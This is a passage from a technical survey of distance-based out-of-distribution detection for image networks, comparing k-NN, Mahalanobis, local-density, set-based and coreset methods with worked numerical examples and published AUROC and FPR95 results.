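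k-NN did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 models. Sun and colleagues had found k-NN almost 25 points ahead of the Mahalanobis score on a contrastive ImageNet network when both used normalised features. On a network of the same kind, Müller and Hein report 47.0% for k-NN and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++. The two papers used different OOD datasets, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, the argument for using neighbours because real features are not Gaussian looks much weaker than it did in 2022, since a score based on an incorrect model of the data can rank inputs better than one that uses no model.

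### Combining neighbours with a Gaussian

Since the two distances fail on different inputs, one could add them. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, do this with the score

−√n · log(rₖ) − D/2 + constant,

where rₖ is the k-NN distance, n the number of entries in the representation and D a squared Mahalanobis distance. Higher values mean more familiar inputs.

The neighbour-distance term uses the normalised penultimate layer. The Mahalanobis term uses only the smallest and largest values that enter each activation layer, a simple non-linear step between a network's main layers. That gives two numbers per layer, so the covariance matrix is small. These values also restore some of the information about magnitude that normalisation removes. The Mahalanobis term uses one mean for the whole training set and needs no class labels. Rajasekaran and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal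 entry of the covariance matrix, which stops directions with very little spread from dominating the distance.

The factor √n in front of the logarithm is a weight on the neighbour term, although Rajasekaran and colleagues say they avoid weighting the two terms because a user would have to pick the weights ad hoc. For a ResNet-18, where n = 512, √n is about 23, whereas the density formula behind k-NN has a factor of n − 1 = 511. The neighbour term therefore counts for much less than it would if both terms were log densities.

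Their AUROC results, in per cent, are:

| Training data and OOD group | k-NN | Mahalanobis part | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.64 | 84.77 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 92.96 | 90.50 | 94.64 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.18 | 70.82 | 78.76 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 82.40 | 79.47 | 85.86 |
| ImageNet, near | 80.81 | 62.77 | 81.38 |
| ImageNet, far | 98.01 | 88.18 | 98.44 |

The combination scores higher in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins. The largest gain, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, comes from house numbers (from 84.15% to 97.69%) and textures (from 83.66% to 90.19%). On handwritten digits and scenes, COMBOOD did worse than k-NN alone. Such mixed results can be expected from a plain sum, because the Mahalanobis part improves detection only where it works well and worsens it elsewhere. COMBOOD's near-OOD result for CIFAR-100 is also below ODIN's 79.79%, despite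 the paper's claim that it beats ODIN in all experiments.

The most practical result is a case study on scanned documents, where k-NN misclassified 79 of 500 test images and COMBOOD 39.

### Adjusting for local density

Neither k-NN nor the shared covariance matrix allows for clusters of different tightness. Suppose representations were single numbers, and the reference set had two clusters:

- a dense one at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4
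- a sparse one at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14

Two new inputs, at 1.4 and 15, are each 1 away from their nearest stored value, so with k = 1 they get the same k-NN score. But stored values in the sparse cluster near 15 are also 1 apart, while those in the dense cluster near 1.4 are only 0.1 apart, so only the input at 1.4 is unusually far from its neighbour. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag every new input that continued the sparse cluster at its usual spacing.

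The *local outlier factor*, introduced in 2000, compares a point's density with that of its neighbours. For a point p and a stored neighbour o, it first computes the reachability distance

reach(p, o) = max(rₖ(o), ‖p − o‖),

where rₖ(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. The maximum stops very small distances from causing extreme values. The local density of p is one divided by its average reachability distance to its k neighbours. The local outlier factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of p, so a value near 1 is ordinary. In the example with k = 1, both new inputs have a local density of 1. The neighbour at 0.4 has a local density of 10 and the neighbour at 14 has one of 1, so the factors are 10 and 1.

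This correction can give an ordinary input a high score when the training set contains near-duplicates. If the representations of near-identical training photographs lie 0.01 apart, an ordinary new picture 0.2 away from them gets a factor of about 20. A larger k makes this less likely.

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *FORTE*, tried the local outlier factor on photorealistic generated images of golden retrievers and volleyballs. The scores varied little and separated generated images from real ones poorly. This experiment tested detection of generated images rather than new classes, so it provides little evidence about ordinary OOD detection.

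A newer method adjusts for direction as well as density. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, fit a small Gaussian around the new input's nearest neighbour:

1. Find the stored vector ẑ nearest to the new vector z.
2. Find the k′ nearest stored neighbours of ẑ. They use k′ = 10.
3. For each entry i, compute the variance σᵢ² of these neighbours around ẑ, and add a small constant so that it can't be zero.
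4. Compute the log density of z under a Gaussian centred on ẑ with these variances.
5. Subtract it from the log density of z under a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. A high result means a suspect input.

Step 4 does for each neighbourhood what the Mahalanobis distance does for a whole class. Up to a constant, the negative log density is

½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²/σᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ log σᵢ².

The first sum is large when z differs from ẑ along a direction in which the neighbours hardly vary. The second sum is large where the data are sparse, so, unlike the local outlier factor, this score partly measures absolute density.

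Step 5 deals with background features, such as brightness or scenery, that are irrelevant to whether the class is new. If an image is unusual only in such a feature, both Gaussians give it a low density and the effect cancels. This requires the two models to treat the background alike, which Ahmadian and colleagues call an idealised assumption.

The local variances also ignore correlations between entries. The Gaussian scales each entry separately, so it can only stretch along the axes of the latent space. If the neighbours lay along a diagonal, with equal variance in both entries, the method could not distinguish a step along the diagonal from a step off it. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried full covariance matrices, which can make this distinction, but saw no improvement. Ten neighbours are very few for estimating correlations among 768 entries.

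They tested the method on fine-grained tasks in which half the classes of a dataset were unfamiliar, and on medical images in which tissue with metastases was. The encoder was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels, by a method called DINO. The table gives AUROC in per cent. It includes k-NNN, a similar method that also rescales distances using the neighbours of the nearest neighbour:

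| Dataset | k-NN | k-NNN | Local likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| Flowers | 80.3 | 90.1 | 91.8 |
| Food | 63.3 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| Lymph node tissue | 62.2 | 74.9 | 80.2 |

These gains over k-NN are large, but Ahmadian and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the test data, so all the numbers are somewhat optimistic. Much of the gain also disappeared when they trained the encoder further on the normal images of each task. The average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 78.8% for k-NN, but only from 78.8% to 81.5% for the likelihood ratio. On food, k-NN then did better than the likelihood ratio, at 80.5% against 77.2%. Local scaling therefore seems most useful when the encoder has not been adapted to the data, and adapting the encoder can achieve much of the same effect.

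### Comparing sets of inputs

All these scores judge one input at a time. With a batch of inputs from the same source, one can instead test whether the whole batch differs from the stored data. *Maximum mean discrepancy* does this by comparing similarities within and between two sets. If X and X′ are random members of the first set, Y and Y′ are random members of the second, and s is a suitable similarity function, then

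MMD² = E[s(X, X′)] + E[s(Y, Y′)] − 2E[s(X, Y)],

where E stands for the average. If the average similarity is 0.5 within the stored set, 0.6 within the new set and 0.3 between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from chance. To find out how much chance could produce, one pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a result as large as the real one.

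Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, applied this test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a fresh test set that other researchers collected to match it. They used the cosine similarity of features that a network had learned without labels. The test found a difference in 15% of trials with 50 images from each set, 70% with 200 and 99.7% with 500, where chance alone would give 5%. The test is therefore sensitive to quite subtle shifts, including ones that involve no new class.

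Set size matters just as much for new classes. On ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult OOD set for ImageNet, AUROC rose from 64.3% for sets of three images to 97.6% for sets of twenty. But the method requires knowing that the twenty images belong together, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications.

Their detector for single inputs, CADet, adapts the idea by making a set from one image. It produces 50 randomly cropped or flipped versions of the new image, then computes their average similarity to each other and their average similarity to transformed versions of 300 stored ID images. It adds the two averages after rescaling the second so that both vary equally on ID data. Both should be lower for OOD inputs, since the network learned to match different versions of its training images.

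The second average is a crude measure because, for vectors of length one, the average cosine similarity to many stored vectors equals the dot product with their mean. CADet therefore measures closeness to one central point and does not capture the individual clusters that k-NN relies on. This shows in the averages, which are 0.321 for ImageNet images and 0.275 for ImageNet-O.

CADet was slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar classes than the Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained with labels, but it has the advantage of not using labels. Its average AUROC over ImageNet-O and a set of plant photographs was 82.86%, compared with 84.82% for the Mahalanobis distance. It did much better on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier, with an average AUROC of 96.12%. On these images, the similarity among versions of the same image was the more informative part of its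 score.

The Forte detector of Ganguly and colleagues takes its measures from research on generated images, which uses them to judge how well a set of generated images matches a set of real ones. Forte calculates them for each new input:

- **Precision** uses a ball around every stored vector that reaches to its k-th nearest stored neighbour. It is 1 if the new vector falls inside any of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
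- **Recall** uses a ball around the new vector that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test inputs. It is the share of stored vectors inside this ball.
- **Density**, as printed, is recall divided by k.
- **Coverage** is 1 if the nearest stored vector lies inside the ball around the new vector.

Precision depends on whether the new input would be among the k nearest neighbours of some stored vector, which reverses the usual search and makes the measure adapt to local density. In the example with two clusters and k = 1, the balls around stored vectors in the dense cluster have a radius of 0.1 and miss the input at 1.4, while a ball of radius 1 in the sparse cluster just reaches the input at 15.

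The other three measures add less information than their names suggest, because with the printed formulas density is a rescaled recall and coverage only shows whether recall is above zero. The density formula is probably a mistake, since it doesn't fit the paper's theoretical values, which are about k/m for recall (with m stored vectors) and about 1 for density.

A more important problem is that an input's recall and coverage depend on which other inputs arrive with it. If a thousand OOD images of the same kind arrive together, they lie close to each other, so their balls are small and contain no stored vectors. If one such image arrives among a thousand ID images, its nearest test neighbours are ID images, so its ball is large and may well contain stored vectors, which can make the image look familiar. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these measures make Forte a two-sample test, but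 say this is usually not a problem because inputs in practice also come from a mixture of ID and OOD data. Whether it is a problem depends on how many of those inputs are OOD.

Forte collects these statistics from three large pretrained networks, models their distribution on ID data, and flags inputs with unusual combinations of them. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its best version had an AUROC of 97.63%. On NINCO, with ImageNet as ID data, it reached 98.34%, against 88.38% for the best competing method tested. These results come from stronger encoders and whole batches of OOD images as well as from the new measures. Without a plain k-NN score on the same three networks, we can't tell how much the measures contribute.

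### Distances in many dimensions

High dimension affects all of these distances. According to the density formula for k-NN, distance is proportional to density to the power −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the density of ID data falls by a factor of 1,000, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows by a factor of 1000^(1/d):

| Dimensions | Growth in distance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
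| 511 | 1.014 |

In a ResNet-18's normalised 512-dimensional feature space, an input in a region a thousand times emptier is only 1.4% farther from its neighbours. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) cites a similar result from 1999: as the number of dimensions grows, the difference between the distances to the nearest and farthest points becomes negligible compared with the distance to the nearest. The paper gives the example of 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube needs sides of about 0.996 to hold ten of them, so a point's neighbourhood extends across nearly the whole space.

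Real representations are not spread evenly. Ahmadian and colleagues estimated that the data in their 768-entry representations locally occupy far fewer than 768 dimensions, which helps explain why nearest neighbours work at all. A difference of 1.4% can also still be useful, because the random variation in distances shrinks too.

Irrelevant entries make detection harder still. Suppose that a new class adds 40 to the squared distance from a stored vector, and that the irrelevant entries vary independently with a variance of 1. Each irrelevant entry then adds 2 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Ten such entries give the squared distance a standard deviation of about 9, so the extra 40 is easy to detect, but 500 entries raise it to about 63, which makes the 40 hard to distinguish from chance variation.

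Ghosal and colleagues respond by changing how the classifier learns. An ordinary network computes a class's score by multiplying each entry of the representation by a weight and adding the products. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, adds only the s largest products for each class. If the products are 2, −1, 0 and 1.5, and s = 2, the class score is 3.5 instead of 2.5. The selected entries can differ between classes and between images, and the rest of training is unchanged. After training, the detector computes the ordinary k-NN score.

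Despite the name, the detector measures distance over the full normalised vector. The restriction applies to the class scores, and it helps because the network learns different features. This makes the paper's theory less relevant than it seems. The theory gives a lower bound on the gap in estimated density between ID and OOD regions, with an error term of almost the same form as Zhao and Lai's rate for k-NN density estimates. Even if the detector did drop the other entries, cutting the dimensions from 342 to a quarter of that would lower the dimension-dependent part of the error term only from 0.98 to 0.91 with the paper's CIFAR-100 settings (k = 20 and 50,000 stored vectors).

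The measured gains are larger. On CIFAR-100, Subspace Nearest Neighbor lowered k-NN's average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% and left classification accuracy about the same (75.59% against 75.14%). On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 18.50% to 14.99% for far-OOD data and from 58.34% to 50.10% for near-OOD images from CIFAR-100. The new features also improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on CIFAR-100. Training took slightly less time than usual, but the method requires labels and a newly trained classifier, so it can't improve an already trained network.

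When Ghosal and colleagues trained the network with a random quarter of the entries instead of the most relevant quarter, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 42.21%. Using fewer entries thus accounts for perhaps 5 of the 16 points gained, and choosing the most relevant ones for the other 11. Training with the least relevant quarter raised FPR95 to 63.96%, well above that of plain k-NN. Keeping about a quarter of the entries worked best. Keeping only 5% made detection worse, probably because the network then loses information that separates ID from OOD inputs.

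## Reducing the stored set to a coreset

A k-NN detector for ImageNet stores feature vectors containing more than two billion numbers in total and, in its basic form, compares every new image with all the vectors. Many of them are redundant because a large training set contains many similar images. The detector can therefore keep only a small subset, called a coreset. Methods for choosing the coreset differ in how they treat dense groups, rare groups and errors in the data.

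### Covering the reference set

One reasonable aim is that no stored vector should lie far from the coreset. For a coreset S, the *covering radius* is

δ = maxᵢ min_{s ∈ S} ‖zᵢ − s‖.

The covering radius δ is the largest distance from any vector in the reference set to its nearest coreset vector, so balls of radius δ around the coreset vectors cover the whole reference set. The *k-centre problem* is to choose a given number of vectors so that δ is as small as possible. The k in the name is the number of centres, written b here to avoid confusion with the k in k-NN.

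The k-centre problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best answer. A simple greedy algorithm comes reasonably close:

1. Choose any vector as the first centre.
2. For every vector in the reference set, record the distance to its nearest centre.
3. Make the vector with the largest recorded distance the next centre.
4. Update the distances and repeat until there are b centres.

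Suppose the representations are single numbers, and the reference set is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and a stray value, 5.0. Starting at 0, the algorithm adds 5.0, which is farthest away, and then 1.0. The point farthest from its nearest centre is now 0.3, whose nearest centre is 0, so the covering radius is 0.3. The smallest radius that three centres from this set can give is 0.2, for example with 0.1, 1.0 and 5.0.

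Teofilo Gonzalez showed in 1985 that the greedy radius is never more than twice the best one. If the greedy algorithm ends with radius δ, some vector lies at distance δ from its nearest centre. This vector and the b centres are all at least δ apart, because the algorithm always took the farthest vector available. If any b balls cover the data, two of these b + 1 vectors must lie in the same ball. If that ball has radius r, the two vectors are at most 2r apart, so r is at least δ/2.

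Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the greedy algorithm for a different purpose, which was to decide which images in a large unlabelled collection people should label. They wanted a network trained on the labelled images to do nearly as well on the rest. They proved that, with probability 1 − γ, the average loss on the labelled images differs from the average loss on all n images by at most

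δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n),

where C is the number of classes, L is the largest possible loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities change from one image to a similar one. The number of labelled images does not appear in the bound, so an extra label improves it only by reducing the covering radius.

This is a useful motivation for spreading the labels out, but the bound is very loose. For their networks, λ₁ contains a factor α raised to the number of layers, where α is the largest sum of weights going into any one unit. With ten classes, 16 layers and α = 2, λ₁ is about 20,000, although the loss in the proof can't exceed 1.41. The theorem also assumes that the network makes no error on the labelled images. A distance-based detector doesn't need these assumptions, because the covering radius limits its scores directly.

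Greedy selection of b centres from n vectors requires b × n distance calculations, because each new centre is compared with every vector. Selecting 1% of ImageNet's 1.28 million vectors takes about 16 billion distance calculations, or 34 trillion multiplications for vectors with 2,048 entries. The selection runs only once, but the amount of computation grows quickly for detectors that store many vectors per image.

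*Random projection* reduces the computation needed for selection by shortening the vectors. It replaces each vector's 2,048 entries with, say, 128 random weighted sums of them. With suitable scaling, squared distances between the short vectors are correct on average, with a typical error of √(2/128), or 12.5%. This corresponds to an error of about 6% in the distance itself. Selection then takes a sixteenth of the multiplications, plus a small number for the projection. PatchCore, a detector of manufacturing defects, uses the short vectors only for selection. It still stores the original vectors and computes its scores from them.

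### How much the scores can change

Let d(z) be the distance from a new vector z to its nearest neighbour in the full reference set, and d_S(z) the distance to its nearest neighbour in the coreset. Removing vectors can't bring the nearest one closer, so d_S(z) ≥ d(z).

It can't push the nearest one very far away either. Let zⱼ be the nearest neighbour of z in the full set. By the definition of the covering radius, some coreset vector s lies within δ of zⱼ. The triangle inequality then gives

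d_S(z) ≤ ‖z − s‖ ≤ ‖z − zⱼ‖ + ‖zⱼ − s‖ ≤ d(z) + δ.

The nearest-neighbour score therefore rises by at most δ. If two inputs' scores on the full set differ by more than δ, the coreset ranks them in the same order. If the threshold stays the same, the coreset detector flags every input that the full detector flagged, and may also flag inputs whose original score was within δ of the threshold.

The bound is less useful when δ is large, as it can be in many dimensions. If the data occupy d dimensions, halving the covering radius takes roughly 2^d times as many centres, or about a thousand times as many for d = 10. A coreset of 1% may therefore have a covering radius as large as the differences the detector relies on. But the bound describes the worst case. In the example, the scores of the six stored points rise by only 0.1 on average, though one rises by the full 0.3. An equal rise for all inputs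 would also not change the ranking.

For k above 1, there is no such bound. The next table compares the full set with the greedy coreset of 0, 1.0 and 5.0:

| New input | Nearest, full set | Nearest, coreset | Second nearest, full set | Second nearest, coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

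For the input at 0.1, the second-neighbour distance rises by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the covering radius is only 0.3. On the full set, this input is more familiar than the one at 0.6, which lies in a gap, but the order reverses on the coreset. The error has no upper limit. If the last two stored points were 100 and 200 instead of 1.0 and 5.0, greedy selection would still have a covering radius of 0.3, but the second-neighbour distance at 0.1 would rise to 99.9.

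This happens because a covering radius of 0.3 guarantees only one coreset point within 0.3 of each original point. The four points from 0 to 0.3 have a single representative, so the second neighbour must come from outside that range.

Weighting each coreset point by the number of original points it represents can fix this. Each original point is represented by its nearest coreset point, so the weights here are four for 0 and one each for 1.0 and 5.0. To find the k-th neighbour, the detector goes through the coreset points from nearest to farthest and adds up their weights until the total reaches at least k. The score is the distance to the last point added. For the input at 0.1 and k = 2, the total reaches four at the first point, so the score is 0.1, as it was on the full set. This distance never differs from the original k-th distance by more than δ, because each original point lies within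 δ of its representative. The detectors below do not use such weights, so a greedy coreset is safest with k = 1.

### Which points remain

With k = 1, a single stray point can make OOD inputs look in-distribution. In the example, an input at 4.6 scores 0.4 because of the stray point at 5.0, the same score that an input at 0.6 gets from the coreset. With the full reference set, a larger k avoids this, because the second-nearest neighbour of 4.6 is 3.6 away.

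Greedy selection almost guarantees that a stray point stays in the coreset, because it always picks the point farthest from those it already has. It also increases the point's share of the stored data, in this example from one in six to one in three. It preserves the region that the data occupy but discards nearly all information about density. For example, a group of ten thousand similar images and a single odd photograph may each get one centre.

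Unlike greedy selection, random sampling roughly preserves density. A group that makes up 5% of the reference set will make up about 5% of a large random sample. A stray image has only a 1% chance of entering a 1% sample, but a rare, legitimate group may disappear for the same reason. If a dataset contains thirty pictures of an unusual dog breed, a 1% sample has a 74% chance of including none of them. Greedy selection would include at least one if the breed lay far enough from everything else.

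A third option is *k-means clustering*, which places b centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Dense regions attract more centres because every point adds to the sum, but distant points add a lot because the distances are squared. For the six points in the example, the centres are 0.15, 1.0 and 5.0, much like the greedy ones. If the reference set instead has twenty images at each of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, greedy selection still chooses 0, 5.0 and 1.0. The best k-means solution puts two centres among the eighty images and one at 5.0, leaving 1.0 without a centre of its own. So k-means falls between the other two methods, and it does not reliably remove extreme strays.

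A k-means centre is an average rather than a stored vector. Some detectors use these averages directly, and others replace each one with the nearest training image, which also lets people see what the detector has stored.

### How small the stored set can be

In their ImageNet experiments, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors, or about 13 images per class. With the contrastive network, the average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. The largest increase was on Textures, from 15.55% to 16.97%, while the result on SUN improved marginally. With the ordinary classifier, the average improved slightly, from 54.68% to 54.32%.

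With k scaled down to 10 to match the smaller sample, the number of sampled vectors in a ball of a given size typically varies by about a third from sample to sample. This matters little if the ID regions are many times denser than those where OOD inputs land. Given these results, a better selection method could recover less than one percentage point on this benchmark, at least at this sample size. Careful selection is more likely to be worthwhile for much smaller stored sets or for data with important rare groups.

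Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, tested k-means centres in a setting where a single class is ID and all the others are OOD. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent for different coreset sizes:

| Dataset | 1% of training set | 10% of training set | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.22 | 94.30 | 94.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.27 | 89.46 | 89.55 |
| ImageNet-30 | 91.06 | 91.51 | 91.63 |

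For CIFAR-100, the classes are its 20 broad categories, and ImageNet-30 is a thirty-class subset of ImageNet. Tack and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough, which for CIFAR-10 means about 50 centres, with a separate set for each of the four image rotations the method uses.

However, this is not a very demanding test of a coreset. CSI multiplies the similarity to the nearest stored vector by the length of the new vector, and adds the output of a second classifier. Neither the length nor the classifier depends on the stored set. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, length alone had an AUROC of 92.70%, compared with 90.12% for similarity alone. Even a poor coreset might therefore have lowered the combined result only a little. The test also did not compare the coreset with a random 1% sample.

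Meissen, Getzner and colleagues (2023), in *How Low Can You Go?*, did compare selected images with random ones, and went down to a single image. Their selection method is similar to k-means. It fits a mixture of M Gaussians to the representations of the training images and keeps the image closest to the mean of each one. They then trained detectors on only these images. The AUROC results, in per cent, are:

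| Dataset | 25 random images | 25 selected images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | 94.85 | 96.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.52 | 92.88 | 94.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 94.16 | 95.13 | 95.79 |
| MNIST (digits) | 96.24 | 97.33 | 98.41 |
| MVTec-AD (product defects) | 95.29 | 98.37 | 98.48 |
| BraTS (brain scans) | 98.09 | 99.12 | 98.75 |
| RSNA (chest X-rays) | 77.08 | 79.18 | 77.97 |

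Selected images did better than random ones on every dataset. In some cases the advantage was larger with fewer images. With a single CIFAR-10 image, AUROC was 90.08% for the selected image and 84.96% on average for random ones. On MVTec-AD, however, one selected image did slightly worse than a random one, while 25 selected images did about 3 points better than 25 random ones. Some MVTec-AD categories, such as screws, show the same object in many orientations, which a single typical image can't represent.

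Meissen and colleagues emphasise that training on a few images can work better than training on the full set. In this table that happens only on the two medical datasets. The BraTS test set has 40 healthy and 40 diseased slices, so its AUROC is computed from 1,600 pairs, and the difference between 99.12% and 98.75% is about six pairs. The larger gain on chest X-rays is more interesting, but on both datasets the detector was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct normal images, so the results are about small training sets rather than small sets of stored vectors. They also report that their selection methods outperform full training in 25 of 67 categories, but this count includes two methods that use labelled anomalies to choose the images.

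*A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models* (Mannix and Bondell, 2023) tests a small reference set more directly. It takes representations from DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels, runs k-means on the normalised vectors, and keeps the image nearest to each centre as an *exemplar*. It uses 40 exemplars for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 600 for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

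Their method, MoLAR, leaves DINOv2 unchanged but trains a small network on top of it, which classifies images by their similarity to the exemplars. This training gives the exemplars an advantage that an ordinary coreset would not have, so the results for the unchanged DINOv2 vectors matter too. All AUROC values, in per cent, use k = 1:

| OOD group | DINOv2, all images | DINOv2, exemplars | MoLAR, all images | MoLAR, exemplars |
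|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 95.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 98.1 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 89.9 | 88.3 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 92.2 | 89.2 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 86.3 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.1 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

With the DINOv2 vectors alone, storing four exemplars per class instead of 5,000 or 500 images lowers detection performance by 1.6 to 3.4 points on the CIFAR datasets. This is a moderate loss for that reduction in storage, and MoLAR's training removes most of it.

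On ImageNet-200, 600 exemplars did better than all 258,951 images, even without extra training. This may be because the full set contains unusual images that make some OOD inputs look familiar when k = 1, while images near cluster centres are more typical. If so, a larger k might also have improved the full set's result. Mannix and Bondell say k = 1 generally works best, but Sun and colleagues had chosen much larger values.

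How the exemplars were chosen mattered more at these sizes than it could have in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Replacing exemplars drawn at random from each class with the k-means ones raised MoLAR's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 89.6% to 94.4%. But the AUROC barely changed (93.2% and 93.1%) for a version that uses labels only for the exemplars.

On ImageNet-200, the coreset cut the search time by about 0.75 milliseconds per image, to 0.002 milliseconds. MoLAR avoids even the remaining 0.002 milliseconds because it has already computed the distances to classify the image. The encoder usually takes far longer than the search, so whether these reductions matter depends on the application. For small devices, the reduction in memory may be more important.

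K-means can miss whole classes when it selects only a few exemplars. Mannix and Bondell selected 202 exemplars from Food-101, which has 101 classes of dish, so there was room for two per class. The exemplars included every class in only a quarter of 20 runs. A detector that uses such a set may flag ordinary pictures of a missing dish as out-of-distribution. If class labels are available, running k-means separately within each class avoids this.

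### Unusual and contaminated data

The stray point at 5.0 could be either a mistake or a rare but valid input. We can't tell which from the distances, and the right way to handle the point depends on which it is.

Meissen and colleagues argue for leaving out rare images even when they are valid. They found that normal chest X-rays with implants, access tubes or severe deformations were among those that gave the worst results. They suggest that storing such images can make diseased lungs look familiar, and that these images deserve special attention anyway. In one experiment, an author without medical training picked 25 clear, well-centred X-rays by eye, after seeing which kinds had worked well. Training on these gave an AUROC of 81.04%, compared with 77.97% for the full training set.

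This makes sense if flagged images go to a radiologist. If the system instead refuses to process them, the same policy systematically excludes patients with implants, and keeping more examples of the rare group would be better than removing them.

A clearer problem arises when the reference set contains images that should not be there, such as a defective product among supposedly normal training images in manufacturing. PatchCore stores a vector for each small region, or patch, of these images and greedily selects a coreset of the vectors. A patch that shows a scratch is unusual, so greedy selection tends to keep it, and similar scratches on new products then look normal. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoftPatch* that this usually affects only the detection of similar defects, because different defects tend to be farther from each other than from normal patches.

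SoftPatch deals with contamination in two stages. In the first, it gives each patch an outlier score by comparing it with patches at the same position in the other training images, and removes the highest-scoring patches before selecting the coreset. Since most of a defective product looks normal, the rest of its patches can stay. Jiang and colleagues tried the nearest-neighbour distance, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor as outlier scores. The nearest-neighbour distance tends to remove valid patches from loosely packed groups, and the Mahalanobis distance may remove small groups because a single Gaussian mostly describes the large ones. The local outlier factor worked best.

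In the example with six numbers, the local outlier factor with k = 2 is 1 for each of the four points from 0 to 0.3, 5 for the point at 1.0, and 17.4 for the stray at 5.0. If the highest-scoring point is removed, greedy selection keeps 0, 1.0 and 0.3, the covering radius falls to 0.1, and the score of an input at 4.6 rises from 0.4 to 3.6.

The second stage handles contaminated patches that escape removal. SoftPatch stores each remaining patch's outlier factor and multiplies the distance to that patch by it, so being close to a suspicious patch lowers an input's score less. If 5.0 had stayed in the coreset, the input at 4.6 would get a score of 17.4 × 0.4, or about 7. The weighting also raises the scores of inputs near rare valid points. Inputs at 0.1 and 0.9 are both 0.1 from the nearest of the original three coreset points, but their scores would be 0.1 and 0.5.

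Jiang and colleagues report that SoftPatch beats earlier methods when the training data contain defects and performs about as well on clean data. The method assumes that defects are rare. If the same scratch appears on many products, its patches form a group, and once the group has more patches than the number of neighbours considered, the local outlier factor scores them as normal. A later version, *SoftPatch+ (2024)*, also removes suspicious patches and reduces the influence of those that remain.

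In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep every stored vector but change its extreme entries. For each entry j, they compute the mean μⱼ over the reference set and a limit dⱼ, a chosen percentile of the absolute deviations from that mean. They then clip the stored values to the range from μⱼ − dⱼ to μⱼ + dⱼ and leave new inputs unchanged.

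The six numbers in the example have a mean of 1.1. A limit of 1.1 allows values from 0 to 2.2, so the stray moves from 5.0 to 2.2 and the other five numbers stay the same. An input at 4.6 is now 2.4 from its nearest neighbour instead of 0.4. But the change also creates a stored point where there were no training data. An input at 2.2 would get a score of zero, although it was originally 1.2 from the nearest stored point.

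On ImageNet, this adjustment lowered k-NN's FPR95 on iNaturalist from 30.40% to 24.75%. Liu and colleagues treat iNaturalist as near-OOD and present the gain as an improvement on difficult inputs. Mannix and Bondell, who follow a newer benchmark, classify it as far-OOD. The adjustment also helped NNGuide, which combines neighbour distances with the classifier's output. NNGuide's average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell from 27.88% to 25.29%, and on CIFAR-10 from 9.63% to 8.72%. The gain was much smaller for a Mahalanobis-based detector.

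These gains are modest, but the adjustment needs no retraining and added only about four seconds to a k-NN evaluation that took more than four minutes. Setting the percentile too low also removes useful variation from ordinary vectors. Liu and colleagues tested on standard datasets without adding wrong images, so their results show that limiting extreme values can help with ordinary training data, but not how well it protects against contamination.

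## Scoring image patches: PatchCore and its successors

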